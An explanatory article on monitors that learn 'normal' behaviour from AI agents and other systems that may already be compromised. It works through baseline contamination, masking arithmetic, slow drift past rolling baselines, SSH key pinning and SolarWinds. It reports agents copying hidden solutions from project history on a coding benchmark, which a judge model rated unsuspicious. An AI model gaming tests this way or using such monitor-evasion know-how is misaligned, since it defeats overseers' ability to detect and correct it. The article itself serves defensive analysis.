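# Trust on first use in AI oversight: monitors that learn what is normal from a system that may already be compromised

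## How a monitor learns what is normal, and what it cannot notice

Trust on first use (TOFU) means accepting an identity or a state at first contact without independent proof, and raising an alarm only if it later changes. The term comes from network security. When a computer first connects to another, it receives a cryptographic key, a long number that identifies the other machine, but it often cannot check whose key it is. Under TOFU, the computer stores the key and compares it with whatever key arrives on later connections. SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines, commonly works this way. Dukhovni (2014) explains in *Opportunistic Security* that later connections are safe from an attacker sitting between the two machines only if no such attacker succeeded during the first one.

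Many monitors of computer systems do the same thing with behaviour instead of keys. They have no independent standard of good conduct, so they record what a system does at first, treat that as normal, and sound an alarm when something departs from it. Some monitors now do this for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out steps such as running commands, reading files or calling other services. Microsoft, for example, sells a service that learns what is usual for each agent and flags departures, such as a jump in the number of sign-ins.

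An attacker may already control the agent when the record begins, or the agent may have picked up a bad habit in training (both count as a compromise here). The record of normal behavior then comes from a compromised agent, so the monitor raises no alarm while the agent carries on as before.

### Baselines and learning periods

A monitor compares new behaviour with a baseline, its record of normal behaviour. The baseline may be a list (such as the countries a user has signed in from), a pair of numbers (such as an average and a typical spread), or a large statistical model. The monitor builds it from what it observes during a learning period. This period usually lasts days, sometimes weeks, according to *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), a handbook from the US standards agency NIST.

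Microsoft says its monitoring of human accounts includes a check for implausible travel between sign-ins, which learns a new user's habits for 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first. Another check looks for unfamiliar devices, networks and places. It stays off for a new user while it learns, which takes at least five days. An intruder who takes over the account during that time won't trigger it, and the intruder's device may be recorded as familiar. Other checks still apply, and some, such as a search for stolen passwords in known breaches, don't depend on the account's history. A long period of inactivity can put a user back into learning mode, so the same gap can recur.

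After the learning period, a monitor may keep its baseline frozen until someone orders a new one, or use a rolling baseline that keeps taking in recent behaviour while older behaviour fades or drops out. Scarfone and Mell call these "static" and "dynamic" profiles. They note that a static profile goes out of date as systems change, and that a dynamic one is vulnerable to an attacker who changes things slowly.

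### Change and harm

A monitor of this kind measures how far current behaviour is from the baseline, which doesn't show whether the behaviour does damage. Gates and Taylor (2006) separated the two in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, their criticism of network monitoring. They defined a change as anomalous if it strays too far from "baseline" activity, and pointed out that they had avoided the word "normal". They declined to define "malicious" because its meaning depends on each site's policy. For example, a military network may forbid the peer-to-peer file sharing that a university considers ordinary.

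Plenty of anomalies are harmless. Gates and Taylor cite a 1990 study of a computer science department's network, where the anomalies turned out to be a flood of broadcast messages, a "babbling" node, a new network protocol and a graduate student's project. Harmful activity that barely looks unusual is more worrying. *From Noise to Signal* (Henshaw and Karmakar, 2026) reports a test of a statistical detector from the OpenSearch log-analysis software on login behaviour in a small test network. The detector missed 74.5% of the 51 scenarios that the researchers had labelled suspicious or worse. The test was small, and such a result depends heavily on which quantities the operator chooses to count, but any detector of this kind can miss harm that barely changes those quantities. Several failed logins followed by a successful one from the same address may look like a break-in to a person but barely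 change an hourly count of failures.

Practical systems often mix the two kinds of test. Microsoft lists six kinds of risk signal for AI agents. Two of them, unfamiliar resources and a spike in sign-ins, compare the agent with its own past. The other four use other information: the agent's permissions, the risk status of the user it acts for, an administrator's finding, or intelligence about known attacks. An agent compromised from its first day could trigger any of those four, but it would trigger the first two only if its behavior changed.

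### How bad behaviour gets into the baseline

Baseline contamination is compromised or unwanted behaviour in the data a monitor learns from. The timing of that behaviour's arrival matters a good deal.

If a system was compromised before its monitor was introduced, every observation in the learning period shows the compromised system, and no earlier record exists for comparison. Both frozen and rolling baselines miss the compromise because recent behaviour matches old behaviour. If someone later repairs the system, the monitor may flag the repair because it changes the system's behaviour.

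If a compromise begins during the learning period, the baseline contains both clean and contaminated data. Whether the monitor later catches the same behaviour depends on the proportions of each and on the statistic it uses. If the misbehaviour stops for a while, a frozen baseline keeps the bad days for as long as it is in use, so the behaviour can return unnoticed. A rolling baseline eventually drops those days, so a later return stands out again, but if the misbehaviour never stops, the rolling baseline fills up with it.

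A frozen baseline works best when the compromise comes after a clean learning period, because the monitor keeps comparing behaviour with the clean original, however slowly that behaviour drifts. With a rolling baseline, the monitor can come to treat the drift as normal. Scarfone and Mell describe an attacker who begins with a small amount of malicious activity and increases it gradually, so that each step looks ordinary compared with the one before. Henshaw and Karmakar, reviewing earlier work, call the resulting loss of sensitivity "baseline normalisation". *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) uses the term "reference contamination" for much the same thing.

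A frozen baseline misses a compromise that was present before learning ended, and a rolling baseline can miss both that and later ones. But legitimate behaviour also changes, and a frozen baseline raises a false alarm at each new task or software update until the operators give up and relearn it. Each relearning is a new first use, in which the monitor learns whatever the system is doing as normal. An operator who relearns a frozen baseline every month without checking what goes into it in effect has a rolling baseline that updates in large steps.

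### Poisoning, and misbehaviour that was simply there

Some contamination is poisoning, in which an adversary supplies data to change what a detector learns. But much contamination isn't intended to affect the detector. Gates and Taylor give the example of the constant scanning of the Internet, in which strangers' machines try address after address looking for an opening. On one arbitrarily chosen day, 138 outside hosts each scanned at least 25,000 addresses at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They made about 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of incoming connections that succeeded. A detector trained on that traffic would have learned to treat scanning as normal, which is why Gates and Taylor consider attack-free training data from a live network unrealistic.

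*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) examined AI agents on Commit0, a test in which an agent must rewrite code that the test's builders removed from a software project. The builders had left the project's history in place, and some agents found the original code there and copied it. After the maintainers removed the history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. No attacker had planted this habit, but a monitor that learned from the model's earlier runs would have recorded the copying as normal.

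The monitor calculates its baseline the same way whether the data contains deliberate poisoning or unplanned misbehaviour, but a defender can assume different things in each case. A poisoner chooses data to do the most damage with the fewest entries, and usually has to insert them from outside, which leaves traces a defender can look for. Unplanned misbehaviour is not optimised against the detector, but it can be present in every observation, with no insertion to discover and nobody suspecting a problem.

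### An example: outbound calls

How much contamination does it take? The following figures are this reference's own calculation, for an invented agent.

The agent normally makes an average of 10 outbound calls a day to other services, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of daily counts from the average) of 2. The alarm sounds when a day's count exceeds the average by more than three standard deviations, which means above 16 calls. If the counts follow a bell curve, about one ordinary day in 740 triggers a false alarm. On misbehaving days the agent makes 30 calls on average, with the same standard deviation, so a monitor with a clean baseline catches such a day easily.

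Now suppose the system misbehaves on a share *p* of the learning days. The learned mean is then 10 + 20*p*, and the learned variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 4 + 400*p*(1 − *p*). The 4 is the ordinary daily variation. The other term comes from the gap of 20 calls between good days and bad days, which the calculation also counts as ordinary variation.

| Misbehaving share of learning days | Learned mean | Learned standard deviation | Alarm sounds above about | A day with 30 calls |
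|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 2.0 | 16 | caught |
| 5% | 11 | 4.8 | 25 | caught |
| 10% | 12 | 6.3 | 31 | passes |
| 20% | 14 | 8.2 | 39 | passes |

The tipping point is at about 9% bad days, so three in a 30-day learning period are enough to pass it. At 10%, the monitor still offers some protection, because roughly three in ten misbehaving days, the busier ones, exceed the threshold of 31. At 20%, the threshold is 39 and practically none exceed it. Most of the rise in the threshold comes from the standard deviation, and little from the mean. Statisticians call this effect masking, because several outliers in the same data can hide one another, and NIST lists it among the problems that affect tests for outliers.

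Even extreme misbehaviour may not trigger an alarm under this rule if it was common enough during learning. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + *k*²) of any set of data can lie at least *k* standard deviations above the mean. For three standard deviations, that limit is one tenth. If more than a tenth of the learning days are bad, they therefore cannot all lie above the alarm threshold, however extreme they are. An agent that made 3,000 calls on 11% of its learning days would push the threshold to about 3,150.

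A longer learning period doesn't help either if the share of bad days stays the same. If 10% of days are bad, thirty days of data put the alarm threshold somewhere around 31, and ten years of data put it very close to 31. The extra data make the estimate more precise, but it still includes the bad days. The operator wanted the threshold of 16 that clean days alone would give.

Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, give the general form of the problem. Suppose a fraction 1 − ε of the data comes from the distribution of interest and an adversary chooses the remaining fraction ε. The adversary can choose it so that two different true distributions produce exactly the same mixture. An algorithm with unlimited data can then learn the mixture perfectly but cannot tell which of the two distributions is the true one.

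Better statistics help up to a point. Suppose the monitor uses the median, the middle value, instead of the mean, and measures spread by the median distance from it, rescaled to match the standard deviation on clean data. In the example, the alarm threshold is then about 17 calls with 10% contamination and about 19 with 20%, so 30 calls would stand out in both cases. Diakonikolas and Kane confirm that for a single bell-curve quantity, the median's error stays in proportion to the contaminated share. But monitoring an agent realistically involves many quantities at once, and the most natural extensions of the median do worse as the number of quantities grows. The method also assumes that bad days are the minority, which the data cannot establish. If the agent misbehaved on every learning day, the mean and median would both be 30 and the threshold would be 36. A monitor that also flagged unusually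 quiet days would then raise an alarm when the agent went back to making 10 calls.

A monitor with a rolling baseline can come to treat a later compromise of the same agent as normal. Suppose the monitor starts with a clean baseline and compares each day with the previous 30, including flagged days. If the agent switches abruptly to 30 calls a day, the alarm sounds for three days as the threshold rises from 16 to 23 to 27. On the fourth day the threshold reaches 31, and 30 calls no longer trigger the alarm. Leaving flagged days out of the baseline would prevent this. It would do little against an agent that adds one call every ten days and reaches 30 after 200 days, because a typical day would stay about five calls below the threshold throughout, though chance might produce one or two alarms. With a frozen baseline, the threshold would remain at 16, and by day 60 the alarm would sound about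 every second day.

### Why people learn baselines anyway

The alternative to learning what is normal is to list what is acceptable or what is forbidden, but nobody can write either list completely in advance. Lists of known attacks are built to catch attacks that have been seen before, whereas Scarfone and Mell say the main benefit of comparing behaviour with a learned profile is that it can detect previously unknown threats. A complete list is even harder to write for an AI agent, which may take on tasks its operators never foresaw.

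Using a second AI model as judge does not solve this problem. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a step in which an agent retrieved the official solution to a bug from the project's history, though it was supposed to fix the bug by itself. Claude rated the step as not suspicious, and recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing it. Their method looks for actions that are more common in one group of runs than in others. A person then judges those actions, because many of the differences reflect legitimate strategy.

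Dukhovni defends unverified encryption on the grounds that the realistic alternative is often no protection at all, and the same argument applies to a monitor that learns from a possibly compromised system. An operator with no specification or trusted record of good behaviour can still use the monitor to notice abrupt changes later, and many compromises begin with an abrupt change.

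## Intrusion detectors that learn from live systems, from 1987

The outbound-call alarm in the previous section is a one-sided version of a rule that the computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Denning hypothesized that anyone who exploits a weakness in a computer will use it abnormally. If so, a program that read the computer's audit trail (its log of who did what) could notice a break-in without a list of known attacks. Later designers applied the idea to other data, such as file contents or the requests a program makes to the operating system. Some took much more care than others over the state of the system at the start.

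### Denning's profiles

A profile in Denning's model describes one measurable aspect of how a subject, usually a user, acts on an object, such as a file, a program or the login system. The profile specifies which audit records count towards the measurement and over what period. It also stores a statistical summary of past values and the limit beyond which a new value is abnormal. One profile might track how often a user logs in at each time of day, another how many password attempts fail per minute, and a third how much processor time a program uses per run.

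Denning gave five ways to score a new value. The simplest compares it with a fixed limit that someone chose in advance. Another reports an anomaly if the new value lies more than *d* standard deviations from the mean of earlier values. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/*d*² of values can lie that far out, whatever their distribution, so with *d* = 4 no more than about 6% of ordinary values trigger an alarm. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many intrusions the rule catches. The other three methods use, respectively, combinations of several quantities, the probability that one kind of event follows another, and the order and spacing of events over time.

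Denning considered it an advantage that the mean-and-deviation method learns what normal activity looks like from observation, so nobody has to know beforehand. She also listed several ways to create profiles, including one she called "first use", which creates a profile automatically the first time a subject uses an object.

The limits start wide, while the system has few observations, and narrow later. This spares new users many false alarms, but Denning recognised that it gives no protection against someone who behaves oddly from the beginning as a cover. Her remedy was to compare such a user with other users as a group. This works if most of the group is clean, but it does little for a one-of-a-kind program that someone tampered with before profiling began. She also warned that a person might escape detection by changing behaviour gradually. Denning proposed a design rather than reporting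 an experiment, and she left open whether the approach would detect intrusions.

### Counting unfamiliar system calls

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, ran an experiment of this kind on programs instead of users. Inspired by the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones, they defined a program's "self" as its normal behaviour. They recorded system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, reserve memory and so on, because a program does its damage through these calls. They monitored only programs that run with full administrator rights, which are more dangerous than ordinary programs and do a narrower range of things.

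For each call, their detector records which calls come one place later, two places later, and so on up to *k* places. Suppose *k* is 3 and the program normally makes eight calls in this order: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. The database then lists "read" and "getrlimit" one place after "open", "mmap" two places after it, and "mmap" and "close" three places after it.

To test a new run, the detector goes through it in the same way and counts the pairs that are missing from the database. Forrest and colleagues give the example of a run in which the fourth call is "open" instead of "mmap". This change produces four missing pairs, including "open" directly after "open". A run of *L* calls contains *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2) pairs, which here is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18, so the mismatch rate is 4 out of 18, or 22%. The detector ignores how often a pair occurs, as well as file names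 and other details that go with each call.

For the main test, the researchers chose sendmail, a mail-delivery program with several known security holes. They wrote 112 messages to exercise as many of its normal functions as they could, including messages of different lengths, forwarded mail, bounced mail and automatic holiday replies. These produced more than 1.5 million system calls. With windows of six calls, the database held only about 1,500 entries, and almost no new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls. The researchers estimated that it covered about 0.00005% of the possible patterns of the operating system's calls. The small share matters because a database that contained every possible pattern would never raise an alarm.

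They then ran attacks on sendmail and on lpr, a printing program with its own database, and counted the unfamiliar pairs. The figures below are for windows of six calls, mostly from one typical run of each event.

| Event | Unfamiliar pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack through a sendmail command-line option | 95 | 4.1% |
| Attack through the system log, four runs | 137 to 470 | 1.5% to 4.2% |
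| Attack through the "decode" mail alias | 24 | 0.3% |
| Attack on lpr | 12 | 1.4% |
| Two attacks on sendmail that failed | 36 and 157 | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Accidental mail-forwarding loop | 58 | 1.8% |

Every attack produced mismatches, which is a good result for so simple a method. But a higher score didn't mean more harm. The forwarding loop, which nobody intended as an attack, and one of the failed attacks both scored higher than the successful attacks on lpr and through the "decode" alias. The experiment also provides no false-alarm rate. The researchers set no threshold for an alarm, and whenever a normal message produced a mismatch, they added it to the database, so their normal messages scored zero by construction.

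The researchers generated the normal traffic themselves and ran the attacks separately, so they had good reason to think the database was clean, but they never state this as a requirement. They worried instead that the learning data might leave out legitimate behaviour and so cause false alarms. For practical use, they suggest that each site could build its database from artificial messages, its own everyday traffic, or both. A site that used everyday traffic would give up the control that the researchers had in the laboratory.

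That control matters more here than for a monitor based on averages. The outbound-call monitor still caught bad days when 5% of its learning days were bad. The database here records only whether a pair has ever occurred, so if the "decode" attack ran once during the learning period, its unfamiliar pairs would enter the database and an identical attack would later score zero. This follows from the method, though Forrest and colleagues did not test it. The database is also specific to one version and configuration of the program, so a site that installs a new version has to trace normal runs again.

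### Tripwire's clean start

Three years earlier, Kim and Spafford (1993) gave explicit instructions about the starting state in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire*. They wrote Tripwire, a program that checks files for changes, after a series of Internet break-ins in which administrators struggled to find all the back doors that intruders had left.

Tripwire stores a hash of each file, a fixed-length number calculated from the file's whole contents. If the file changes, the hash almost certainly changes too. The hash must be long enough that an intruder cannot alter a file and then adjust it until its hash matches the stored one. Kim and Spafford calculated that a workstation of the time could produce such a match for the login program in 0.42 seconds with one common 16-bit checksum, and in four hours with a 32-bit one. By default, Tripwire therefore used two different 128-bit hashes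 for each file. The database also holds attributes such as a file's owner, permissions and size. The administrator chooses which attributes to check for each file, because some changes are normal, such as a log file growing.

Tripwire's instructions for administrators who want the most assurance begin with a clean copy of the operating system on a machine with no network connection. The administrator builds Tripwire there and creates the database while nobody else can use the machine. The administrator then puts the database, the settings and the Tripwire program on read-only media, and must run every later check from that copy. Linux Journal's *Intrusion Detection for the Masses* says that a tool of this kind is not worth the effort unless its database comes from a clean system.

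This advice is practical for files because somebody else has a master copy. Kim and Spafford describe another set of tools, from Texas A&M University, that came with a list of hashes for known versions of common system programs. With such a list, an administrator can check those programs even on a machine that has been in use for years. Behaviour usually has no master copy, because no supplier can provide a known good record of when a particular office's staff log in or which files they open.

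Starting from a clean system also gives less protection over time. Files change for many unforeseen reasons, and administrators told Kim and Spafford that the ability to update the database was among Tripwire's most important features. In interactive mode, Tripwire prompts the administrator about each changed file, and answering yes replaces part of the original record with a record of whatever is now on the disk. Kim and Spafford warn against automating updates too far, because updates need as careful a review as the alarms do. Their evidence that Tripwire worked was a set of reports from users. Several had caught intruders, others had discovered unannounced changes by colleagues, and one had found a failing disk. Nobody can tell from such reports how many intrusions Tripwire missed.

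### Official guidance and the closed world

Scarfone and Mell, in their handbook for NIST, call it "a common problem" that products which learn profiles accidentally include malicious activity. Their remedy, given in parentheses, is that administrators can sometimes edit the profile to remove activity they know to be malicious. That helps only if someone has already found the activity by other means. They also note that a short learning period may miss a maintenance job that moves large files once a month, so the job will trigger an alarm when it next runs. A longer learning period makes this less likely, but it also gives an intruder more time to appear while the product is learning.

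Scarfone and Mell's handbook dates from 2007 and has no successor. NIST published a draft revision in 2012 but never completed it. In 2022 the agency said on the handbook's page that it had retired the draft because the comments it had collected no longer applied to current technologies or threats, and that it would announce any work on new guidance.

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made a broader criticism in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), which asked why network operators made so little use of learned detectors after years of research. Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike them. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from ordinary activity and has to treat everything else as suspicious. This is safe only in a "closed world", where the examples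 cover all ordinary activity, and network traffic varies far too much for that.

Sommer and Paxson added that mistakes have worse consequences in security than elsewhere. A shopping site loses little by recommending the wrong book, but each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. They advised researchers to aim at narrower tasks and to find out what a detector is actually responding to, but they did not conclude that learning was useless.

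Most of these objections apply even if the learning data is clean. The observation about operators holds up less well today than the reasoning, since large companies now sell learned detection as a standard product.

### Learning periods and undetected intrusions

The chance that an intruder is present while one of these products learns depends partly on how long the learning takes, and the learning periods are fairly short. Microsoft's check for implausible travel takes 14 days or 10 logins. Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps, which monitors the use of online services, has an initial learning period of seven days. Microsoft Defender for Identity, which monitors the servers that control logins on an office network, has used about four weeks for its check on additions to sensitive groups. IPThreat's blog post *How Do You Know Your Network Anomaly Detection Is Actually Tuned* gives a longer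 range, often 30 to 90 days, but this is a general estimate and not a product specification.

Dwell time is how long an intruder goes unnoticed. *M-Trends 2026* reports a median of 14 days for the break-ins that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated during 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 146 days in 2015, according to the security news site Fixed Intel. In Mandiant's latest data, the average was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get themselves hired under false identities, according to Endigest, a service that summarises technical articles with AI.

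So the median dwell time is about the same as a typical learning period, but this matters less than it seems to, because long intrusions add disproportionately to the risk of contamination. In an invented example of ten intrusions, nine last 14 days and one lasts 122. The long one accounts for almost half of the days on which an intruder is present. It accounts for even more of the worst case, in which the intruder is present on every learning day. A 14-day learning period fits inside a 14-day intrusion only if both start on the same day, but it fits inside the 122-day intrusion on any of 109 starting days. The long intrusion therefore accounts for 109 of the 118 ways in which the worst case can happen, or 92%.

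A detector can miss an intrusion even if the system was compromised for only part of the learning period. With the outbound-call rule from the previous section, two bad days out of 14 would raise the threshold to about 35 calls, so a typical bad day of 30 calls would pass.

Dwell-time figures cover only intrusions that somebody found, so the published median leaves out the cases that matter most for a baseline. It probably also leaves out many very short intrusions, which a company's own staff stop within minutes without calling in investigators. These omissions make it hard to tell how far the published median is from the median for all intrusions. The median also varies with how the victim learns of the intrusion. In Mandiant's data for 2024, it was 5 days when the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom demand, and 26 days when an outside organisation raised the alarm. In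 2025, according to Fixed Intel, outsiders informed the victim in 34% of cases.

The comparison also cannot show how many baselines are contaminated. That depends on how often intrusions occur in the organisations that install these monitors, and on whether the intruder's actions change anything the monitor counts. Mandiant attributes much of the recent rise in dwell time to intruders who hide in edge devices, the equipment at the boundary of a network, which often produces none of the usual monitoring data. An intruder who stays there may add nothing to a baseline of user logins. The North Korean workers are a clearer case because they use their accounts from the day the employer creates them. The monitor has no earlier, honest history to learn from, so its profile of the account's usual behaviour describes the impostor.

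### What a monitor would have learned during the SolarWinds intrusion

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their networks. In *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* (2021), the company traced an intrusion into its own systems back to September 2019. The intruders inserted a back door into Orion in February 2020, and customers began to receive it in signed updates that March. The security company FireEye discovered it in December. Up to 18,000 customers had installed an affected version, but the intruders exploited only a small fraction of those customers.

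FireEye (2020), in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain*, described how the back door avoided attention. It stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation. It then disguised its network traffic as Orion's reports to SolarWinds and stored what it collected in Orion's ordinary configuration files. The intruders also gave their machines names that matched those in the victim's network and used Internet addresses in the victim's country.

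The rest of this example is inference from those reports. Suppose a customer with an active back door had installed a behaviour monitor in June 2020 and let it learn for 30 days. The baseline for the Orion server would have included the back door's regular contact with the intruders' domain and its disguised reports. If the intruders had already moved on to other machines, the baseline would also have included their logins there. A monitor that had learned its baseline before March and then stopped learning would have had a better chance of detecting the back door, since the contact with that domain was new. A monitor that relearned only during the first week after the update would also have had a better chance, if the back door was still inactive that week.

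Tripwire would have reported that the Orion file had changed. But the administrator was expecting an update, and the file carried SolarWinds' valid signature, so the administrator had good reason to approve the change. Starting again from the supplier's copy would not have helped, because that copy contained the back door. Kim and Spafford's instruction to begin with a clean distribution works only if the supplier's copy is clean. A system-call database would have had a similar problem, because it would have needed new records of normal runs for the new version of Orion, and that version included the back door.

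FireEye, itself a victim, found the intrusion through a small change to an employee's account. A member of its security staff noticed that the account had a second phone registered for confirming logins and called the employee, who had not registered it.

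## SSH and the unverified first key, from 1995

FireEye's phone call to its employee was an out-of-band check, or verification through a channel that neither the monitored system nor a possible attacker controls. SSH depends on the same kind of check the first time a user connects to a machine. Tatu Ylönen, a Finnish computer scientist, published SSH in July 1995 to replace older login programs that exposed passwords to anyone listening on the network. SSH records one key per machine at first contact instead of building a statistical profile, so it is easier to work out exactly which attacks that record can reveal.

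### A first connection

An SSH server has a host key, which is a pair of keys. The server keeps the private key secret and sends the public key to anyone who connects. In the original design, which Ylönen (1996) described in *SSH*, the user's program (the client) encrypted a random number with the public key, so that only a holder of the private key could read it. Current versions use a digital signature instead. Both methods prove that the machine at the other end holds the private key, but not that it is the machine the user wanted.

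The client therefore looks up the server's name in its own list of known hosts. If the name is there with the same key, the connection goes ahead. If the name is missing, OpenSSH, a widely used version of SSH, reports that the authenticity of the host "can't be established" and shows the key's fingerprint, a hash of the key short enough for a person to read. Neef and Wisiol (2022), in *Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?*, explain that the user should now get the genuine fingerprint through a separate channel, for example from the server's administrator, and compare the two. If the user answers "yes" without checking, the client still stores the key. Storing a key for later comparison is called pinning.

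If the name is in the list with a different key, OpenSSH prints a large warning that the remote host's identification has changed and closes the connection. The warning lists two possible explanations, an eavesdropper and an ordinary change of key, because the client can't tell them apart. To connect again, the user must delete or replace the stored key.

### Why the designers accepted an unchecked key

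In 1996, Ylönen's client normally accepted an unknown host's key without checking it, though cautious users could set it to refuse. Ylönen wrote that this default made SSH usable in most environments. The plan was to check keys later through a public key infrastructure, a system in which trusted organisations vouch for keys, but none existed yet for ordinary servers.

Ten years later the official standard still allowed a first connection with an unchecked key. Ylonen and Lonvick (2006), in *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture*, compared this with the older programs people would otherwise use, such as telnet. An unverified SSH connection still protects against an attacker who only listens, and fails only against one who actively gets between the two machines. They also argued that ease of use decides whether people adopt a security tool, and that an unused tool provides no security.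 They conceded that skipping the check weakens each connection that does so, but believed that allowing it would improve the security of the Internet as a whole.

The standard recommends against skipping the check, and recommends that software should not normally allow unchecked connections by default. It presents skipping the check as a help during a "transition time" until a key infrastructure emerges.

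Neef and Wisiol cite a count of close to 21 million SSH services on the Internet in May 2022, though nobody can say how many there would have been under a stricter rule. The transition never ended. Ylonen, who designed SSH, wrote in *SSH Key Management Challenges and Requirements* (2019) that a working infrastructure still existed only for encrypted websites. By then he thought that trust on first use "has become a problem". He argued that it worked well in small networks with few changes and knowledgeable users, but offered little security in large ones where machines come and go.

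### What a pinned key can reveal

An interceptor puts a device between the user and the server. As Ylonen and Lonvick explain, the device presents its own public key to the user and opens a second connection to the real server, posing as the user. The device can't present the server's genuine key because it lacks the matching private key, which it would need to decrypt or sign the traffic. If the user has already stored the genuine key, the client detects the mismatch and displays a warning.

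The comparison gives a different result in other situations. The table assumes that the user accepted whatever key arrived at the first connection.

| Situation | Key the client receives later | Changed-key warning |
|---|---|---|
| An interceptor arrives after a clean first connection | The interceptor's | Yes |
| An interceptor is present at the first connection and stays | The interceptor's | No |
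| An interceptor is present at the first connection and then leaves | The server's genuine key | Yes |
| An intruder controls the server itself | The server's genuine key | No |
| An interceptor has stolen the server's private key | The server's genuine key | No |
| The administrator replaces the key | A new genuine key | Yes |

An attacker who intercepts a user's first connection to a server must intercept every later one to avoid detection, whatever network the user connects from. Suppose someone first connects from a laptop on a café's wireless network, where an attacker is intercepting traffic. The next day the user connects from the office and receives the server's genuine key, and the client warns that the key has changed. This is better than keeping no record of keys, but the warning comes late. If the user logged in with a password at the café, the attacker already has it. The warning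 also appears on the office network, where nobody is intercepting traffic, so a user who doesn't investigate may blame that network.

An attacker who arrives after the first connection can sometimes avoid the warning too. Gutmann (2011), in *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?*, describes a tool that intercepted a connection and announced a different version of the SSH protocol from the one the server used. The two versions had separate keys, so the client had no stored key for the new one and treated the connection as a first one. The user saw the mild question about an unknown key instead of the alarming message about a changed key. OpenSSH has since dropped the older protocol version.

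Comparing keys doesn't help if an intruder controls the server, because the server still holds its private key and passes every check while the intruder reads whatever the user types. Ylonen and Lonvick write that there are "no mitigating factors" in this case. A host key at best identifies a machine, and it can't do that when several machines share it. Ylonen came across a technically skilled organisation in which 30,000 machines shared one host key, so anyone who copied the private key from one of them could impersonate any of the others.

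A monitor that learns its baseline from a compromised AI agent is more like a user connecting to a compromised server than one connecting to an interceptor. An interceptor impersonates a genuine server, and when the user later reaches that server, its key doesn't match the stored one, which exposes the substitution. If an agent already had a hidden bad habit when its monitor began to learn, the fault is in the agent itself, and there is no separate copy without the habit whose behaviour could later expose it.

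Unlike SSH, a monitor of behaviour may raise an alarm when the misbehaviour stops, as in the outbound-call example. An intruder can enter a server, leave and return without changing the key that SSH checks. Pinned tool definitions for AI agents share SSH's limitation, since a tool can begin to behave differently while its description stays the same.

### Whether people check

Everything so far assumes that users accept the first key unchecked. A user who compares the fingerprint properly would catch an interceptor at the first connection, so the risk depends on how many users do this.

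Gutmann planned to test whether users would notice a false key whose fingerprint resembled the real one. An attacker can produce such a key by generating many and keeping the closest match. In Gutmann's example, both fingerprints begin with 86:9c:cc and end with d7. Gutmann first asked support staff at two large organisations, with several thousand computer-literate users, how many people had called or emailed to verify a server's key when it had changed over the past several years. The staff could neither remember nor find a record of any. Gutmann then cancelled the experiment, because users seemed to accept even a completely different fingerprint without verifying it.

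Later papers tend to cite this result, but the evidence for it is weaker than the citations suggest. It comes from the memory and records of support staff, so it would miss a user who asked a colleague or looked up the fingerprint on an internal web page. It also doesn't show how many users stopped connecting when they saw the warning. Still, if checking had been common among thousands of people over several years, someone would probably have contacted support.

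Even an expert like Spinellis admits, in *Why Key Fingerprints are Important*, to seldom checking fingerprints, reasoning that an attack during a first connection is unlikely. Spinellis then mistyped the name of a server at SourceForge, a site that hosts software projects, as "soruceforge", and an unrelated machine answered. Spinellis accepted its key and noticed the error only at the password prompt. Checking the fingerprint when asked to accept the key would have been a good defence against this mistake, which can happen without anyone intercepting the connection.

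Experiments have measured how well people compare fingerprints when they try. In *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?*, 661 participants compared fingerprints in one of several formats and faced a simulated attack that used a false fingerprint. The attack succeeded 6% of the time with the best arrangement and 72% with the worst, so the format evidently matters a great deal. But the experiment required participants to compare fingerprints. An SSH user trying to get on with something else may skip the comparison, and then a better format doesn't help.

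There seems to be no comparable experiment on SSH's changed-key warning. Ylonen wrote in a 2019 paper that users don't understand the warning, but he based this on Gutmann's enquiry and his own experience with large companies. His company sells software for managing SSH keys, so it has an interest in the problem being serious.

One figure in the same paper suggests why people might learn to ignore the warning. Ylonen estimates that an organisation with 100,000 servers easily reinstalls 2,000 a day, and a reinstalled server usually has a new key. Even if an attacker intercepted one connection every day, only about one key change in 2,000 would be an attack. An employee who accepted every change without checking would almost always be right, but would have no protection against the attack.

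### GitHub's new key

Such a change affected a very large number of people at once in March 2023. GitHub stores software projects, and many programmers use SSH to send their work to it. *We updated our RSA SSH host key* (2023) reports that the private half of one of GitHub's host keys had briefly been visible in a public project. GitHub believed someone had published the key by accident and had no reason to think anyone had abused it, but replaced it as a precaution at about 05:00 UTC on 24 March.

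Users whose clients had stored the old key saw the full warning, including the line "IT IS POSSIBLE THAT SOMEONE IS DOING SOMETHING NASTY!" Some had seen the new key briefly from about 02:30, while GitHub was preparing the switch. On a mailing list for developers of the Perl language, Dave Mitchell asked whether GitHub had really changed its key, "or am I seeing a genuine man-in-middle attack, or what?" Mottram (2023), in *Re: github changed ssh key?*, replied with a link to GitHub's announcement. Asking the list was a sensible way to handle the warning, and a count of calls to GitHub's support staff would have missed it.

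Automated programs had no one to ask about the changed key. Johnson's *GitHub's new rsa ssh host-key* (2023) reported the change on a mailing list hosted by Argonne National Laboratory, and one reply came from someone who had received more than 100 emails about failed jobs from a system that builds and tests software. GitHub also had to update its own tool that fetches code for such jobs. Most users received the repaired tool automatically, but those who had pinned an exact version and used it with an SSH key had to change their settings by hand.

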